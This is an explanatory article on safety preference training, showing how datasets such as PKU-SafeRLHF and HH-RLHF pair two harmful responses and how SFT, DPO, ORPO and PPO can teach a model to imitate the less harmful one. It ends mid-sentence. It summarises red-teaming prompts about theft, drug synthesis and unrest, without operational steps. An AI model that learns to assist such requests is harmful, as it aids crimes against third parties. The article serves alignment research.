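# How preference training can teach a language model to imitate harmful responses

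## Preference data, and why a chosen response can be harmful

Developers of language models usually finish training with preference data. For each prompt, they collect two responses and have a person or another model mark the better one. They then adjust the model to favour responses like the marked one. Much of the training meant to stop models from assisting with crime or producing abuse works this way. But the marked response only has to be better than the other one, so it can still be harmful.

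*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes a clear example from the Peking University safety dataset of the same name. A user announces a plan to steal classified information from a government database and asks for the most effective way to do it. Both responses help with the theft, but one covers more of the operation and the other is shorter and less detailed. The annotators judged both unsafe, assigned them to the same harm categories and gave both the highest of three severity grades. They then marked the longer response as more helpful and the shorter one as more harmless. Training on either label, even the harmlessness label, therefore presents the model with a response that helps with the theft as the better answer.

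*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual terms. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses. The response marked as better is called "chosen", which means only that it won the comparison, and the other is called "rejected".

### Relative labels and absolute labels

A relative label ranks two responses against each other, while an absolute safety label classifies a single response as safe or unsafe. The relative label doesn't determine the absolute one, because "B is safer than A" can be true whether B is a polite refusal or a slightly less complete set of criminal instructions. The second case is a both-unsafe pair, in which both responses are harmful by an absolute standard. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi et al., 2024) reports that nearly half of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are both-unsafe.

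The way researchers collect safety data makes such pairs likely. They need prompts that provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as red teaming, and a model that sometimes complies. Ji, Hong and colleagues avoided chat models, which have usually had safety training. They took base models from Meta's Llama family, trained them to follow instructions using a general-purpose dataset called Alpaca, and sampled varied responses to each prompt. When such a model complies twice, the annotator has no safe response to pick. The guidelines still require annotators to rank two responses with the same severity grade for safety, unless their content is highly similar.

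In one worked example from those guidelines, a user wants to protest against the government or "fundamentally solve the problem". The first response plans an armed overthrow. The second plans street protests stirred up through fake accounts and misleading posts. The guidelines grade the second as moderate harm and correctly rank it as the safer of two bad responses. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) call this an "illusion of choice", because a reader of the finished dataset assumes the annotator picked a good answer when the annotator only avoided a worse one.

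Helpfulness labels can also favor harmful responses when they ignore harm. *BeaverTails*, an earlier dataset from the same Peking University group (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), defines helpfulness independently of harm. Its example is a request for a method of making methamphetamine, where a thorough step-by-step answer counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. The later PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines apply the same principle to two answers to a question about stealing corporate secrets. Both give the same instructions, and the shorter one is judged more helpful.

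On a harmful prompt, a helpfulness label will often favour the more dangerous response, because the accuracy and detail that make a response helpful also make it dangerous. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this conflict in their data. Scoring models that they trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness comparisons. These models would have scored near chance if the helpfulness labels had merely ignored harm. Models trained mainly on harmlessness comparisons also did much worse than chance at predicting the helpfulness comparisons.

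The distinction affects which pairs a developer can repair. The BeaverTails rules always rank a safe response above an unsafe one for harmlessness, so, annotation errors aside, a harmful response can be chosen only over another harmful response. Under a helpfulness label, it can also be chosen over a refusal. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses would fix a pair in which a harmful response was chosen over a refusal, but not a pair in which both are unsafe, because there is no safe response to choose.

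### What the two main datasets contain

Most of the research on this problem uses PKU-SafeRLHF or Anthropic's HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF labels each response as safe or unsafe, so researchers can use the labels to find harmful chosen responses, while HH-RLHF records only which response was preferred.

A comparison record in PKU-SafeRLHF holds a prompt and two responses. Each response has an absolute label, safe or unsafe, and each unsafe response also has one or more of 19 harm categories and a severity grade of minor, moderate or severe. Two separate relative labels compare the responses, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The PKU-SafeRLHF team also collected single overall preferences that weigh the two qualities against each other. The 28 annotators used suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4 and assigned the absolute labels first, so whoever ranked two responses already knew whether both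 were unsafe. The 2024 version has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled prompt-response combinations and 166,800 comparisons.

Not all papers that name PKU-SafeRLHF use that version. Duan and colleagues describe a release with 333,963 labelled combinations and 361,903 comparisons, the same figures that Ji, Liu and colleagues give for BeaverTails. Other papers use a subset of about 30,000 comparisons. Results on "PKU-SafeRLHF" from two papers may therefore rest on different prompts and annotators.

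The BeaverTails figures also give some idea of how reliable each type of label is. Crowdworkers agreed with one another about 82% of the time on the absolute safety label, but only about 61% of the time on which response was more harmless. Deciding whether a text is harmful seems easier than deciding which of two texts is more harmful, at least when many of the texts are bad.

The HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset comes from Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, which offered two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness part, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response. The "chosen" response in a harmlessness pair is therefore the one the worker did not pick. *Red Teaming Language Models to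 Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same arrangement, in which a scoring model learns from such pairs to give more harmful responses lower scores.

Each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, so the harmlessness conversations drifted towards worse content, and Bai and colleagues thought the data "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". Once a conversation has gone wrong, the next two responses are probably more likely to both be bad. The researchers also left "harmful" undefined and let workers rely on intuition. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

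HH-RLHF has roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, but no absolute safety labels or severity grades. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that a silly exchange about alphabet soup counts as much as one about violent crime. Anyone who wants to know whether a chosen response is harmful has to judge it again, by hand or with a classifier.

### How training uses a preference pair

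Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer trains the model to make example responses to prompts more probable, without comparing one response with another. The examples are normally demonstrations of good behaviour, but developers also use the chosen responses in a preference dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) recommends this as a first step when no suitable fine-tuned model exists. If a chosen response is harmful, SFT trains the model to imitate it.

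A reward model uses both halves of the pair. It is a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and developers train it so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. The standard link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_w))}{\exp(r(x,y_w)) + \exp(r(x,y_l))} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

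Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\exp$ is the exponential function, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 imply that annotators pick the first response about 73% of the time, and so do scores of −5 and −6. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A pair of unsafe responses therefore gives the reward model evidence about which one is preferred, but not about how either compares with a refusal.

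In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring responses. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. A penalty also discourages the model from straying from a reference model, normally a frozen copy saved after SFT. In this stage, a harmful chosen response affects the language model only through the reward model's scores, because the language model does not train directly on the response's text.

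Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the mathematical solution to the RLHF problem, in which the best possible model $\pi^*$ and the score are tied together:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that is very expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, that contains only probabilities from the two language models:

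$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over preference pairs from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and the reference model assigns it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 when the model in training gives $y$ the higher probability. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The loss falls as the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses grows relative to the same gap under the reference model.

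This loss has no term for whether a response is safe in absolute terms. PKU-SafeRLHF labels each response as safe or unsafe, but standard DPO doesn't use those labels. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) writes the full record as $(x, y_w, y_l, h_w, h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ equal 1 if the corresponding response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It includes these labels because "preferred responses are not always safe".

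### The claim and its two readings

Duan and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO "also learns to mimic and generate such harmful" chosen responses, which reduces its harmlessness. They attribute this to the ratio $\rho(y_w)$, which compares the chosen response's probability under the new model with its probability under the reference model. In their account, training pushes that ratio up whether or not the response is safe.

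Duan and colleagues call a chosen response "noisy" if a classifier judges it toxic or if it is more harmful than the rejected response. The second case is an annotation error, which more careful annotators could correct. But the annotators of the government-database pair correctly ranked the shorter response as less harmful. The argument about imitation applies to that pair too, so it differs from the more familiar complaint about bad labels.

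"Hurting harmlessness" can also mean two things, depending on what the trained model is compared with. It can mean that training on harmful chosen responses leaves the model less safe than it was before training (the strong reading), or only that the model ends up less safe than cleaner preference data would have made it, even if it improved (the weak reading). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model responds safely to 50% of a set of harmful prompts before training, to 70% after DPO on data with many harmful chosen responses, and to 85% after an otherwise identical run on cleaner data. Only the weak reading is then true. Duan and colleagues write that DPO enhances harmful content and so increases harmfulness, which suggests the strong reading, but in their own experiments DPO on the human-labelled pairs made the starting model less harmful.

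The strong and weak readings require different evidence. Testing the strong reading requires measuring the model's safety before and after training. The result depends heavily on the starting model, because one that already complies with most harmful requests has little safety to lose. A drop in safety would not show that the chosen responses caused it, since training on cleaner data might also have reduced safety. Testing the weak reading requires two training runs that differ only in the data, one using the original data and the other a cleaner version. Researchers can clean the data by dropping the offending pairs, which also shrinks the dataset, by swapping the labels where the rejected response is safe, or by writing new chosen responses, which may be better in ways unrelated to safety.

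## What the training objectives do to a harmful chosen response

A model with only three possible responses is enough to work out what each objective does to a both-unsafe pair. Suppose the model can answer a harmful prompt with a very harmful response A, a less harmful response B or a refusal C. The dataset has one pair for this prompt, A and B, and the annotator correctly marked B as less harmful. Before training, the model gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C a probability of 0.10, so 90% of its responses are harmful. The reference model has the same probabilities. The objectives differ mainly in how they change the probability of the refusal, which isn't in the pair.

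### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT on the chosen response has a loss with a single term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Each training step lowers the loss by moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, the direction in which the log-probability of the chosen response rises fastest. If the chosen response is B, the loss reaches its minimum only when the model gives B every time. The model then no longer gives A, but it also no longer refuses, so the total probability of a harmful response rises from 90% to 100%.

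A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. If training could adjust the three logits independently, the first SFT step would raise B's logit in proportion to 0.55 and lower A's and C's in proportion to 0.45 and 0.10. Each decrease is proportional to the alternative's current probability, regardless of how harmful that alternative is.

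In a real model, SFT may not reduce A. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and two sets of instructions for the same crime share much of their wording, so training on one can make the other more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Both became more likely, and the rejected responses sometimes had the higher log-probability. The SFT loss has no term for rejected responses, so nothing in it counteracts the increase in their probability.

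### The DPO gradient

DPO does have such a term. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive the following direction of training:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\, w \,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_l) - \beta \log \rho(y_w)\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the same as in SFT and raises the probability of the chosen response, while the second lowers the probability of the rejected response. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, shrinks as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and grows if the opposite happens.

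In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) regard the shrinking weight as a flaw. In the pairs they consider, the chosen response is a refusal, and DPO largely stops reinforcing it once its log-probability has risen somewhat more than the harmful response's. When the chosen response is harmful, the same shrinking weight limits how long DPO reinforces it.

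The limit can be loose. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of B against A must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the weight drops to 0.1. That is a change of about 22 in log-odds, but if each response is 200 tokens long, an average shift of about 0.055 in log-probability per token is enough to produce it.

Zhao and colleagues also write the gradient in terms of logits. DPO raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. If the three logits in the example could move independently, the refusal's probability would still change, because the probabilities must sum to 1. It would rise while A was more likely than B and fall once B was more likely. Here A and B start level, so the refusal's probability falls from the beginning. By the time B is nine times as likely as A, the probabilities are about 0.094 for A, 0.844 for B and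 0.063 for C. Total harm has risen from 90% to 94%, which fits the strong reading of the claim. If A had started at 0.80 and B at 0.10, the same shift in logits would have raised the refusal's probability from 0.10 to 0.15.

Real networks don't have a separate dial for each response. A parameter change that lowers A may also lower B. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, express the effect of training on a single pair this way:

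$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big\|^2 - \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\rangle$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes during training. The squared length on the right comes from pushing up that log-probability and is never negative. The inner product measures how much the two responses' gradients point in the same direction. If the inner product exceeds the squared length, the chosen response becomes less likely even though the loss is falling.

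Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response cannot lose probability when responses are one token long and training leaves the network's internal representation of the prompt fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning changes that representation, and several research groups have observed chosen responses losing probability under DPO. This loss is plausible when both answers assist with the same crime, because Razin and colleagues found that the risk tended to be higher for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals than for pairs with one of each.

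### Three policies with the same DPO loss

The gradient gives the direction of a training step, while the loss determines which end results count as equally good. A and B have the same reference probability, so the reference model cancels out of the loss for this pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Only the ratio of A's probability to B's matters. The table compares three policies, or ways of distributing probability over the responses, that all make B nine times as likely as A.

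| Policy | A (very harmful) | B (less harmful, chosen) | C (refusal) | Total harm | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | −log P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.693 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.083 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 83% | 0.589 | 0.29 |
| Refusing | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.589 | 2.41 |
| Complying | 0.0999 | 0.8991 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.589 | 0.11 |

The DPO loss is the same for a policy that refuses nine times out of ten and for one that refuses once in a thousand. Changing $\beta$ changes the loss by the same amount for both policies.

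All three policies produce less of A than the reference model. If A were scored as three times as bad as B, even the complying policy would reduce the harm score, from 1.8 to 1.2 per response, so the relative label carries some safety information. But a safety rate weights A and B equally, and by that measure the complying policy is worse than the reference model.

### Adding an SFT term

Some developers want to stop chosen responses from losing probability, so they add an SFT term to the preference loss:

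$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the term adds $\lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\|^2$ to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability grows. Unlike DPO's contribution, this addition isn't scaled by a weight that shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens.

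On the example pair, the SFT term breaks the tie in favor of the complying policy, the most harmful of the three. Before scaling by $\lambda$, the term is 0.11 for the complying policy, 0.29 for the middle policy and 2.41 for the refusing policy, so the complying policy has the lowest combined loss for any positive $\lambda$. The policy that minimizes the combined loss gives B with certainty.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same example to argue *for* the SFT term. Its reference model also gives three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and its dataset has a single pair containing the first two, but the third response is the worst. DPO can reach its minimum loss while giving that bad response half the probability. The SFT term prevents this and leaves only the best response. The arithmetic is the same in both examples,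 but the SFT term helps only when the response outside the pair is worse than the chosen one.

Liu and colleagues' method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), adds an imitation term to the DPO loss. They point out that this term changes the direction of the gradient, whereas $\beta$ changes only the size of each example's contribution. They also prove that an idealised version of RPO performs nearly as well as any policy that the preference data covers well. A pair of harmful responses contains no refusal, so the proof gives little assurance that RPO would nearly match a policy that refuses, unless pairs from other prompts establish how refusals should score.

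RPO doesn't have to imitate the chosen responses. Liu and colleagues use them in their experiments but allow other targets, such as responses from the initial model. If the imitation term in the example applied to the refusal, it would be 1.79 for the middle policy, 0.11 for the refusing one and 6.91 for the complying one. The safest policy would then have the lowest loss. However, their theory requires the preference data to cover whatever the term imitates, and someone would have to supply a refusal for each prompt with a harmful chosen response.

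Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) goes further than RPO by dropping the reference model. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, designed it for machine translation and gave the SFT term a coefficient of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference term in the example initially pushes B up with a strength of 0.05, so the SFT push is 20 times as strong. They scored three translations of each sentence and labelled the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. They warn that SFT alone caps a model's performance at the quality of its training examples. Imitating the best of three competent translations is reasonable, but when both responses in a pair are unsafe, the SFT term trains the model to imitate a harmful one.

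Hong and colleagues' method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), also does without a reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) groups it with CPO for this reason and because both include an SFT term. ORPO's main term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. To this it adds a small penalty based on odds, the probability of a response divided by the probability of not giving it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P(y_w)/(1-P(y_w))}{P(y_l)/(1-P(y_l))}\right)$$

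For long responses, $P$ is an average per token, but in the example it can stand for the ordinary probability. Because ORPO's preference term uses odds, it depends on more than the ratio of B to A. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the term is about 0.030 for the middle policy, 0.097 for the refusing policy and 0.012 for the complying one. Both the preference term and the SFT term are therefore lowest for the complying policy. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the SFT term dominates.

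DPOP, part of the Smaug training framework, is more limited. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), its extra factor keeps log-likelihoods high when the chosen and rejected responses differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues note that the factor acts only while the chosen response is less likely than it was before training. In the example, B's probability has risen under the middle and complying policies, so neither incurs a penalty. Under the refusing policy it has fallen from 0.45 to 0.09, and DPOP pushes it back up. DPOP does not penalize a model for refusing more if the added probability comes from A, but it does penalize the large shift from B to C that would make the model safe.

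### Why a reward model can favour a refusal outside the pair

In RLHF with PPO, the language model doesn't train on B directly, but the reward model still learns from the same pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, while some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. A "PPO solution" here means the result of fitting a reward model to the pairs as well as possible and then optimising the language model perfectly against it.

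The proof rearranges the equation behind DPO so that it gives the best policy for any reward model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ cancels in the DPO loss, so this policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss on the pairs. If either loss is at its minimum, the other is too.

For the second half of the theorem, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three actions, to which the reference policy assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). The dataset contains one pair, in which the first action beats the second. If a policy gives those two actions probabilities $a$ and $b$, its DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes the loss, although it mostly takes an action that the reference policy never takes. PPO cannot produce this policy, because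 the formula multiplies the score's contribution by the third action's reference probability, which is zero.

This difference between the methods disappears in the A, B and C example, where the refusal starts with a probability of 0.10. When every response has a nonzero reference probability, each of the three policies in the table is the PPO solution for some reward model. These reward models differ only in how they score the refusal. All three score B above A by $\beta \log 9$, so they fit the pair equally well.

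With $\beta = 0.1$, small differences in reward score separate the three policies. If the reward model scores B and C equally, training leads to the middle policy. If it scores C 0.38 higher than B, training leads to the refusing policy, though under the Bradley-Terry model that gap means an annotator would pick the refusal over B only 59% of the time. If it scores C 0.53 lower than B, which corresponds to the refusal winning 37% of the time, training leads to the complying policy. The preference pair does not determine C's score, and a modest change in that score moves total harm from 10% to 99.9%.

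Other prompts can determine the score for C, the refusal, because a single reward model scores every prompt and response in the dataset. If refusals beat harmful answers on many other prompts, the reward model may learn to score refusals of dangerous requests highly. It can then do the same on the prompt where the dataset offers only A and B, since a high score for C is consistent with that comparison. In the example, about one in ten of the language model's early samples would be a refusal, and if the reward model scored those highly, PPO would make them more common.

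For the same reason, the labels on the other prompts matter a great deal. Harmlessness labels should teach the reward model to favour refusals, while helpfulness labels may teach it to score them below B. The reward model can also be wrong about responses unlike those in its data. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses, and both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses missing from the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one set of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO avoided this error because its penalty for moving away from the reference policy applied to the responses it sampled. That penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so it helps less when the reference model complies 90% of the time.

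DPO also trains a single network, so training on one prompt can change the responses to another too. In Razin and colleagues' analysis of one-token responses, a pair from another prompt shifts probability on the current prompt towards that pair's chosen response, provided the network represents the two prompts in sufficiently similar directions. They found that this condition almost always held. Refusals chosen on other prompts could therefore raise C and lower B, even when the current prompt's pair contains no refusal. Zhao and colleagues worry about the same kind of spillover because standard DPO has no term that restrains unseen responses, which could equally be harmful.

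PPO uses the refusal's score on the prompt directly in training, while in DPO any gain for the refusal is a side effect of updates made for other pairs. This is a reason to expect PPO to handle pairs with two unsafe responses better, and PPO did produce much safer models in Xu and colleagues' experiments on PKU safety data. But the theorem doesn't prove that PPO will do better, because the outcome depends on what the reward model has learned about refusals.

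### Duan and colleagues' two arguments

Duan and colleagues argue that DPO reinforces harmful chosen responses because it maximises the ratio $\rho(y_w)$. One part of the gradient does push $\rho(B)$ up, because raising it lowers the loss when everything else is fixed. But the loss depends on the gap between $\log \rho(B)$ and $\log \rho(A)$, and DPO can widen that gap while B becomes less likely. The complying and refusing policies have the same loss, although $\rho(B)$ is about 2 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Whether a network learns to imitate B depends on how much the gradients for A and B overlap and on what it learns from the other pairs.

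The argument is much stronger for SFT on chosen responses, and for RPO, CPO and ORPO when they imitate those responses, because each has an explicit term that shrinks as B becomes more likely. It can also apply to a DPO pipeline as a whole, because developers often run SFT on the chosen responses first. Any imitation from SFT is already in the reference model, so DPO measures its changes from a starting point where B is more likely.

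The remedy that Duan and colleagues consider first is to discard the chosen response and train only against the rejected one. For the example, DPO's loss would become

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This removes the push towards B, but the loss now only makes A less likely and does not determine what replaces it. A's probability could go to B as easily as to C. In a full language model, it could also go to meaningless text, and Duan and colleagues expect what they call catastrophic unlearning, in which the model loses its general usefulness. They therefore propose contrasting the rejected response with responses that the model generates itself.

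Their second argument is that a small difference in harmlessness between the two responses can invalidate the weight $w$, which normally reflects how badly the model misorders a pair. The formula doesn't support this. The weight depends on $\beta$ and on how far the model has moved from the reference model on the two responses, and it contains no measure of harm. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $\rho$ equals 1 for every response and the weight is $\sigma(0)$, or one half. A pair containing a refusal and bomb-making instructions therefore starts with the same weight as a pair of almost equally harmful answers. Later the weights diverge according to how easily the model can tell the responses apart, which it might do by length or tone.

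A small difference in harm can still affect the weight indirectly, by splitting the annotators almost evenly, which keeps the weight near one half. Suppose that many annotators compare A and B, and only 55% choose B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average loss is lowest when the odds of B against A are about 7.4 times their starting value. At that point the weight is 0.45 for the labels that favour B and 0.55 for those that favour A, and the updates from the two groups of labels cancel.

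The weight affects training even when it is nearly constant, although Duan and colleagues might argue otherwise. The small difference between weights of 0.45 and 0.55 stops DPO from pushing B up indefinitely, as the 55% majority would do without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without the weight could make a model degenerate. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, the gap can keep growing, and the weight shrinks as it does.

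Duan and colleagues have a stronger argument about wrong labels. A wrong label reverses the sign of the bracketed part of the gradient, so training pushes the probability of the more harmful response up and that of the less harmful one down. A correctly labelled pair of unsafe responses doesn't cause this reversal, but DPO gives it the same initial weight as a pair containing a refusal, even though the unsafe pair provides no direct evidence that refusing is better.

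## What happens to response probabilities during training

Researchers who track response probabilities during DPO training often find that both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely, with the rejected response's probability falling faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this effect. If DPO teaches a model to imitate harmful chosen responses, those responses should become more likely during training.

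The chosen response's probability can rise before it falls. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, tracks the chosen response's implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho(y_w)$, which is positive when the response is more likely than under the reference model. With standard DPO, this reward rose briefly and then declined steadily, so a measurement from early in training could suggest imitation where a later one would not.

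Razin and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, call the effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers the preference loss and yet

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is lower after training than before. The same comparison can be made for a single pair.

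Any probability the chosen response loses goes to other responses. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. This standard is relative to the chosen response, so "benign" does not mean safe. In the earlier example, displacement is benign if the less harmful response B loses probability to an equally harmful answer. It is also benign if B loses probability to a refusal, but only this second shift makes the model safer.

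### Single-token experiments

Earlier papers attributed displacement to the SFT stage before DPO, to training with many examples at once, or to models with too little capacity. So Razin and colleagues tried DPO on a single prompt with responses one token long. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement about whether the ends justify the means. They used SFT to teach three models to reply with words such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one random prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this ten times for each pair of words and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

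| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Gains for words with a similar meaning | Gains for words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variant of "No" | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" | none listed |
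| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

In the largest fall, which was benign, Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03. Almost all of the lost probability went to lower-case "yes", with or without a leading space (the model treats these as separate tokens), so the model still agreed with the statement. The catastrophic cases all came from pairs of words with similar meanings. For instance, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

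These figures are the largest falls between any two steps. The paper's appendix shows that in four of the six rows, the chosen word was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the gains belonged to variants of "no". The experiments show that displacement can occur with a small dataset and short responses, with or without an SFT stage, but they are weaker evidence that a model ends up giving the opposite answer.

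### Why similar responses lose probability together

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. It also has an output vector for each token, and a token's logit is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden embedding. With one-token responses, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's output vector and away from the rejected token's. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. "No" and "Never" presumably share much of what makes them negative, so the remaining difference may have little to do with disagreeing. Tokens whose output vectors point along that difference gain the most:

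$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;\propto\; \big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \big\rangle + c$$

Here $z$ is any token outside the pair, $W_z$ is its output vector, and $c$ is the same for every such token. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. Features unrelated to the vector for "No" therefore mostly determined which tokens gained probability.

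Longer responses bring in more than the output vectors, because the model produces a new hidden embedding at every position. To analyse this, Razin and colleagues treated the embeddings as if training could adjust them directly. The overlap between the two responses' gradients, which can make the chosen response less likely, then depends on how similar the embeddings of one response are to those of the other. Each inner product between two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2, set by the model's predictions at those positions. About 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked. They simplified by setting all of them to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

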